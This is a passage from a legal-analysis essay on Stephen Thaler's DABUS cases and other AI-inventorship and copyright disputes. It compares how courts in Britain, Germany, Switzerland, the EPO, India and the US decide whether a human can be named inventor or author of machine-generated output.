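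Birss imagined a burglar who breaks into Thaler's office, copies DABUS's invention and applies for a patent in his own name. The office would grant it, and the patent would be valid. If the burglar then settled by signing the patent over to Thaler, Thaler would own it outright. If the burglar refused, Thaler could sue him for breach of confidence. Birss thought it would be odd if the court could hold that the burglar had wronged Thaler but not that Thaler had the better claim to the patent. He saw no insurmountable barrier to a rule in Thaler's favour, though he did not need to decide the point.

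The majority, Arnold and Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing, accepted much of this history and agreed that the office should not investigate whether an applicant's statements are true. But they held that it can reject a statement that is defective on its face, as it already does when a company claims a patent through an assignment to somebody else. Thaler's form needed no investigation because, even if everything on it was true, it gave him no right to a patent. The UK Supreme Court agreed, although the Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys had intervened in support of Birss's reasoning.

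The majority had the better reading of the form, which asks for "the person or persons" the applicant believes to be the inventor. Birss's approach would also have let Thaler keep a patent without proving he was entitled to it, because only a rival claimant could challenge him. Birss acknowledged this and thought Parliament had intended it. But he also pointed out that the majority's result was odd, because if Thaler had falsely named himself, the office would have accepted his word and the patents would have gone ahead.

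### Nobody

Under British patent law, nobody currently owns an invention with no human creator. Elisabeth Laing wrote that if the inventor is a machine, no person has a right to apply for a patent. The machine's owner can keep the output secret, but once it is public, others may use it unless another right covers it.

The campaign's main objection is that this weakens the incentive to build inventive machines and to publish what they produce. How much secrecy would result depends on the invention. A manufacturer could hide a new chemical process for years, but anyone who buys a fractal bottle can see its shape. The campaign has a stronger argument about the cost of bringing products to market. It says that most of the money in medicine goes on clinical trials rather than finding the drug. Even if a machine found a drug for almost nothing, a company might not pay for the trials if its competitors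 could copy the result.

Lawrence Lessig, Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid and two colleagues supported Thaler in a brief to the US Supreme Court in the patent case. They argued that the ruling against him put billions of dollars of investment at risk and threatened American competitiveness. Yanisky-Ravid and other law professors also filed a brief in the copyright appeal, in which they called the Copyright Office's guidelines "somewhat paradoxical" for requiring applicants to show a human contribution in AI-generated works.

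The D.C. Circuit replied that machines do not respond to economic incentives. That is true, but Thaler was concerned with the people who build and run them. The court's better answer was that those people can still claim copyright in works they make with AI's help. This solves most of the problem if wholly autonomous output is rare, but it does not help with the kind of work Thaler said he had. The judges added that any remaining harm was a matter for Congress, and noted that the Copyright Office had recommended against changing the law in January 2025. Lord Kitchin likewise treated the purpose of the patent system as a policy question outside the appeal.

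Gervais argues in *The Machine as Author* (2020) that output which does not result from human creative choices belongs in the public domain, free for all to use. Ginsburg and Budiardjo accept in *Authors and Machines* (2019) that some output will be "authorless", but think the machine's designer or user will often qualify as the author.

Others would protect the output without automatically giving the rights to the machine's owner. Samuelson argued in *Allocating Ownership Rights in Computer-Generated Works* (1986) that the rights should usually go to the person who used the program. George and Walsh, in *Artificial intelligence is breaking patent law* (2022), proposed a separate kind of protection for AI-generated inventions. That would let a legislature choose a shorter term than a patent's usual 20 years if machines make inventing cheaper.

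The choice depends partly on facts that neither side has established. The campaign's summary of its case gives no figures for how many inventions would go unmade or unpublished without patents. Companies invested heavily in AI while Thaler was losing his cases, which suggests that the lack of protection has not seriously deterred them so far. But that is weak evidence about fully autonomous invention, because most of those companies could still name a human inventor.

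## Naming the person behind the machine as the creator

Lord Kitchin said the British case "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to use DABUS as a tool. Earlier, at the Supreme Court hearing, he had asked the patent office's barrister, Stuart Baran, what the office would have done if Thaler had named himself as the inventor. Baran replied that "there would have been no objection, we wouldn't be here today", because the office does not check whether the person on the form devised the invention. The exchange appears in the High Court of Justice's *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), a later judgment on Thaler's attempt to name himself.

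On 22 December 2023, two days after losing in the Supreme Court, Thaler filed forms in Britain and at the European Patent Office that named him as the inventor. He argued that he qualified because he had caused DABUS to produce the inventions. He had already made the same request as a fallback in Germany and Switzerland, where it eventually succeeded, but it failed in Britain and at the European Patent Office.

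The fallback is hard to reconcile with Thaler's earlier argument. In a German appeal that began in 2020, he acknowledged that the patent office would have accepted his name as inventor, but said that giving it would have breached his legal duty to tell the truth (record published by the Artificial Inventor Project, 2023).

### Four requests in Germany

Patent applicants in Germany must name the inventor on an official form. By the time the application for the fractal container reached the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, Thaler had proposed four ways of meeting that requirement. The court ruled on each in *Decision X ZB 5/22* (2024).

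Thaler's preferred version named DABUS, "c/o Stephen L. Thaler, PhD", as the inventor. The court refused it because a machine cannot be an inventor. He then asked the court to declare that he need not name anyone. The court also refused this request, reasoning that the law needs no exception because an applicant who has used an AI system can still name a human being.

Next, Thaler offered to name himself on the form and add a sentence to the patent's description saying that an AI called DABUS had created the invention. The court did not object to the form, but thought the added sentence made it unclear whether DABUS was an aid Thaler had used or the true inventor. The procedural rules also barred adding it at that stage.

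The version that succeeded named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The court read this as presenting DABUS as a means Thaler had used, and treated the added statement as legally irrelevant. The successful wording, in which Thaler gets DABUS to create something, could describe the same events as the unsuccessful wording, in which DABUS creates it.

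For inventorship, the court requires "a human contribution that has significantly influenced the overall success". This test comes from German law on joint inventors, under which a contribution need not be inventive in itself. It excludes contributions that made no real difference to the solution and work done on another person's instructions. A human can meet the test even if the applicant thinks the AI system did most of the work.

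The court did not decide whether making, owning or possessing the system is enough of a contribution, or whether the person must have done something more directly related to the invention, such as special programming or training, starting the search, or choosing among the results. It also did not find that Thaler had invented the container. The German patent office does not normally check claims about who the inventor is, and anyone who thinks they are the real inventor can sue for the patent.

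The Artificial Inventor Project interprets the ruling more broadly than its wording, saying that under German law a human "need only cause an invention to be made". The court referred to significant influence, which is narrower than causation, and Germany's summary for WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, uses the court's term.

### Recognising the invention in Switzerland

The Swiss court went further than the German one and held that Thaler was an inventor. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's judgment, *B-2532/2024* (2025), is also unusual because the judges asked for evidence of how DABUS had made the invention. Thaler wrote in a declaration that the system had converted its chains of concepts into natural language, "which I then provided to my attorneys". Both sides agreed that he had helped to supply the data and train the system. The court inferred that he had also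 recognised the result as patentable, and held that all this together was enough to make him an inventor.

Scholars disagree about which person behind an AI system should count as the inventor. The candidates include whoever assembles the data, whoever sets the problem, and whoever recognises that the output is a patentable invention. The Swiss judges described the last view as the majority one and found it understandable, because patent law is concerned with the result, not how it was reached. A person who makes an invention by accident can still patent it. The judges were not persuaded that paying for the system should be enough. Züst, Ling and colleagues (2025) note in *AI cannot be an inventor* that the court left the exact threshold open.

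The Federal Administrative Court's press release, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), describes an inventor as someone who contributes substantially, recognises the invention and applies for a patent. The judgment does not require an inventor to apply. If it did, the bottling-firm engineer would not be an inventor when her employer filed the application.

The evidence that Thaler recognised the invention was weak. He sent a text to patent lawyers, which suggests that he thought it might be valuable. But in the statements he filed in Britain and at the European Patent Office, he wrote that "the machine rather than a person identified the novelty and salience" of the invention. The Swiss court did not discuss that claim in its judgment. Thaler still had to pay five-sixths of the court costs, because being named as the inventor himself was only his third choice.

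### Contradictory forms in Britain and at the European Patent Office

Thaler stated in an addendum to the forms he filed in December 2023 that DABUS had conceived of the invention. He wrote that he had not built the system to solve any particular problem or trained it on any specially relevant data, and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria".

Thaler's claim failed in Britain because he had contradicted his own form. Michael Tappin, the deputy judge who heard the appeal, applied the Supreme Court's rule that the patent office can reject a statement that is "obviously defective". He gave the comparable example of an applicant who names himself and Dr X as inventors, then adds that Dr X devised the invention and that he is only Dr X's employer.

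Thaler said that his view of the facts had not changed, but that the Supreme Court's ruling had changed his understanding of the law. Tappin did not find this logical, because the ruling had not changed what makes a *person* an inventor. Abbott argued that the law was uncertain and that Thaler could reasonably believe he qualified, since a person might do so by designing, training or owning the system, causing it to produce the invention, or being the first person to appreciate the output. Tappin declined to say what would be enough to make someone an inventor, and disregarded the German and Swiss rulings because they concerned different statutes.

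Thaler also complained that his openness about the AI system had put him at a disadvantage. Tappin agreed that an applicant who named himself and did not mention the system would have met no objection, but said he could not let this affect his decision. He also held that Thaler had filed the new application too late to benefit from the date of the earlier one. Tappin refused permission to appeal in November 2025, as NIPC Law's *The End of DABUS?* (2025) reports, and the Court of Appeal later also refused it.

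The European Patent Office's appeal board was more sympathetic in principle. In *T 0528/25* (2026), it accepted that someone who makes "a causal contribution to the invention" can be its inventor even if an AI system essentially developed it. The board reasoned that European law allows patents on such inventions but also requires a human inventor, so patents would be impossible if no human could qualify. This is a reason to want a human inventor, but it does not show that there always is one. The board only asserted that there is, on the grounds that using an AI system requires "some human input or influence".

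Thaler lost because of how he had completed the form. Like Tappin, the board found that the original addendum contradicted the form. In a softer version, Thaler said he had caused DABUS "to conceive of the invention", but he also credited DABUS with spotting the novelty, which the board called "the core work of an inventor". He then offered, in German, the sentence that had succeeded in Germany. The board rejected it partly because he had used a European form meant for applicants who are not the sole inventor. The German form also serves sole inventors, and there he had stated that the inventor was the applicant.

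In January 2026, Thaler offered his name as inventor without commentary. The board acknowledged that this might solve the problem but ruled that it came too late, because the examiners had twice invited him in 2024 to file another request and he had declined. CMS's *DABUS at the European Patent Office* concludes that applicants must name a human without adding anything that contradicts the claim. Applicants can still be open about using AI, as long as they don't claim to be the inventor and then deny it elsewhere in the application.

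### An offer Thaler declined in India

Under India's copyright statute, the author of a computer-generated picture is "the person who causes the work to be created". According to Thyagarajan, the registrar held in August 2026 that *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* was original enough for copyright and that Thaler had caused its creation.

That made Thaler the author, but he would not agree unconditionally to replace DABUS's name with his own, so the registrar refused the application. The registrar left him free to seek a remedy using corrected details. Thaler had turned down in India the kind of recognition he was seeking as a fallback in Europe. He presumably wanted to preserve the test case, which the Delhi High Court will next hear in March 2027.

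The registrar's reasoning went further than the statute required. He wrote that "autonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work", and that the law recognises the "mastermind" behind it. Thaler may have conceived the process, but nothing suggests that he had this picture in mind before the system produced it. The statute's word "causes" supports the registrar's conclusion better than the idea of a mastermind.

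### Control and conception in the United States

Thaler tried a similar argument in the American copyright case, but too late. He had told the Copyright Office that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship", and he first claimed to have instructed and directed his AI system in the district court. That court held that he had given up the argument by not making it to the Copyright Office. The D.C. Circuit noted that his opening brief on appeal challenged this finding in a single sentence, which was not enough to revive the argument.

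The appeal judges therefore did not decide whether building and running the machine made Thaler the author. They said a human author could be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence", but did not say how much that person must contribute.

The US Copyright Office concluded in its January 2025 report on copyrightability that users of current AI systems do not control the output enough through prompts alone to be its authors. They can still claim copyright in what they add themselves, such as creative changes to the output.

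Jason Allen is challenging that approach in federal court in Colorado. He used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* reports that he refined it through more than 600 prompts and compares his use of AI to using a camera. According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, the Office says he must limit his claim to his own contributions.

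Allen's case tests human control better than Thaler's because Allen has always claimed to be the author. In 2025 he hired the lawyer behind the parallel challenge to the human-authorship rule, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* (2024). In January 2026 the Copyright Office asked the court to rule in its favour, and the case was still undecided on 7 July, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared.

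Under US patent law, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention. The US patent office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) describes conception as having "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand". A general goal or research plan is not enough. The guidance treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and applies the same conception test whether or not the inventor used one. It replaced guidance from February 2024 that used the test for joint inventors. The office now says that the joint-inventor test does not apply when only one human is involved, because an AI system cannot be a joint inventor.

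On Thaler's own account of events, he would probably fail the conception test, because he gave DABUS no problem to solve and it reached the solution before he knew of it. He could argue that he formed the idea when he read the output. The guidance does not say whether that would count, but its rule for new plants suggests it would not, since an inventor must have helped to create the plant as well as recognized that it was unique. Haug Partners' *Swiss Court Signals More Lenient Approach to AI Inventions* (2025) also considers the Swiss standard low compared with the American one. It compares the Swiss ruling with the earlier American guidance, but the comparison still holds under the new version.

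The US patent office generally presumes that the named inventors are the real inventors, so an applicant who doesn't mention the AI's role might get a patent there too. A competitor could still challenge the patent in court.

### Whether any machine works alone

The German court was confident that applicants could always find a human to name, relying on the claim that no existing system searches for technical solutions "without any human preparation or influence". Its sources included a 2019 study of AI and inventorship that Noam Shemtov wrote for the European Patent Office. The Swiss court cited the same study for the more specific claim that AI systems cannot yet identify problems and develop solutions without a human contribution. In 2020, the patent scholar Daria Kim made the related argument that there is no good reason to separate human from machine ingenuity as long as computers depend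 on human instructions for solving a problem.

These doubts are reasonable in the case of DABUS. The main evidence that it worked without a user's input is Thaler's own account, including a paper he published in 2021. The Swiss patent office questioned the paper's scientific basis and told the court that DABUS could not have made the invention without further human help, but did not say what that help must have been. The court doubted DABUS's autonomy but left the question open.

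The general claim has held up less well. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that one of its internal Claude models had found the core of a new algorithm with no human input. The algorithm determines whether some combination of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions, a famous problem in logic. The result refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption that any method for solving this problem would need time that grows exponentially with the problem's size.

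Anthropic's staff had still built and trained the model, and people had defined the problem and established its importance decades earlier. The German court's premise therefore holds if "preparation" includes building and training the system. But then it holds for every machine, and does not show that anyone made a *significant* contribution to a particular result. The Swiss version is harder to defend because, on Anthropic's account, the model found the core of a solution without human help, though it did not have to discover that the problem was worth solving. Kim's argument is also weaker for a general-purpose model, whose makers need not know how to solve the problems it will be given.

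European patent law does not protect an abstract algorithm, so this result would not itself raise an inventorship dispute there, but a similar result in drug design or engineering could. If training the model were enough to make someone an inventor, its developers might be inventors of everything their customers found with it, and if starting the search were enough, the inventor might be someone who typed one sentence. The German court avoided choosing between such roles because Thaler claimed all of them himself.

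### Credit for people who devised nothing

A causal test can credit people who devised nothing, depending on what counts as a cause. If owning the machine were enough, a court that refused to give Thaler the invention by accession, as the machine's owner, would have to give it to him as the "inventor". That would be hard to reconcile with the British definition of an inventor as the "actual deviser".

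The German test would exclude Abbott's house guest, who merely sees the output first, and a technician who starts the machine on someone else's orders. The Swiss court looked for several contributions, including recognizing the result, but neither court required the human to have thought of the solution.

Thaler's fallback claim to be the inventor himself is strongest if his original account of DABUS is wrong. There is a respectable case for naming him, since patent law already rewards accidental discoveries and German law accepts joint inventors whose own contributions were not inventive. But an accidental discoverer is usually the first to understand the discovery, and Thaler says that DABUS understood it before he did. If he is right, he is claiming credit for a discovery that had already been made. If DABUS only produced text that meant nothing until he read it, he looks much more like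 an inventor.
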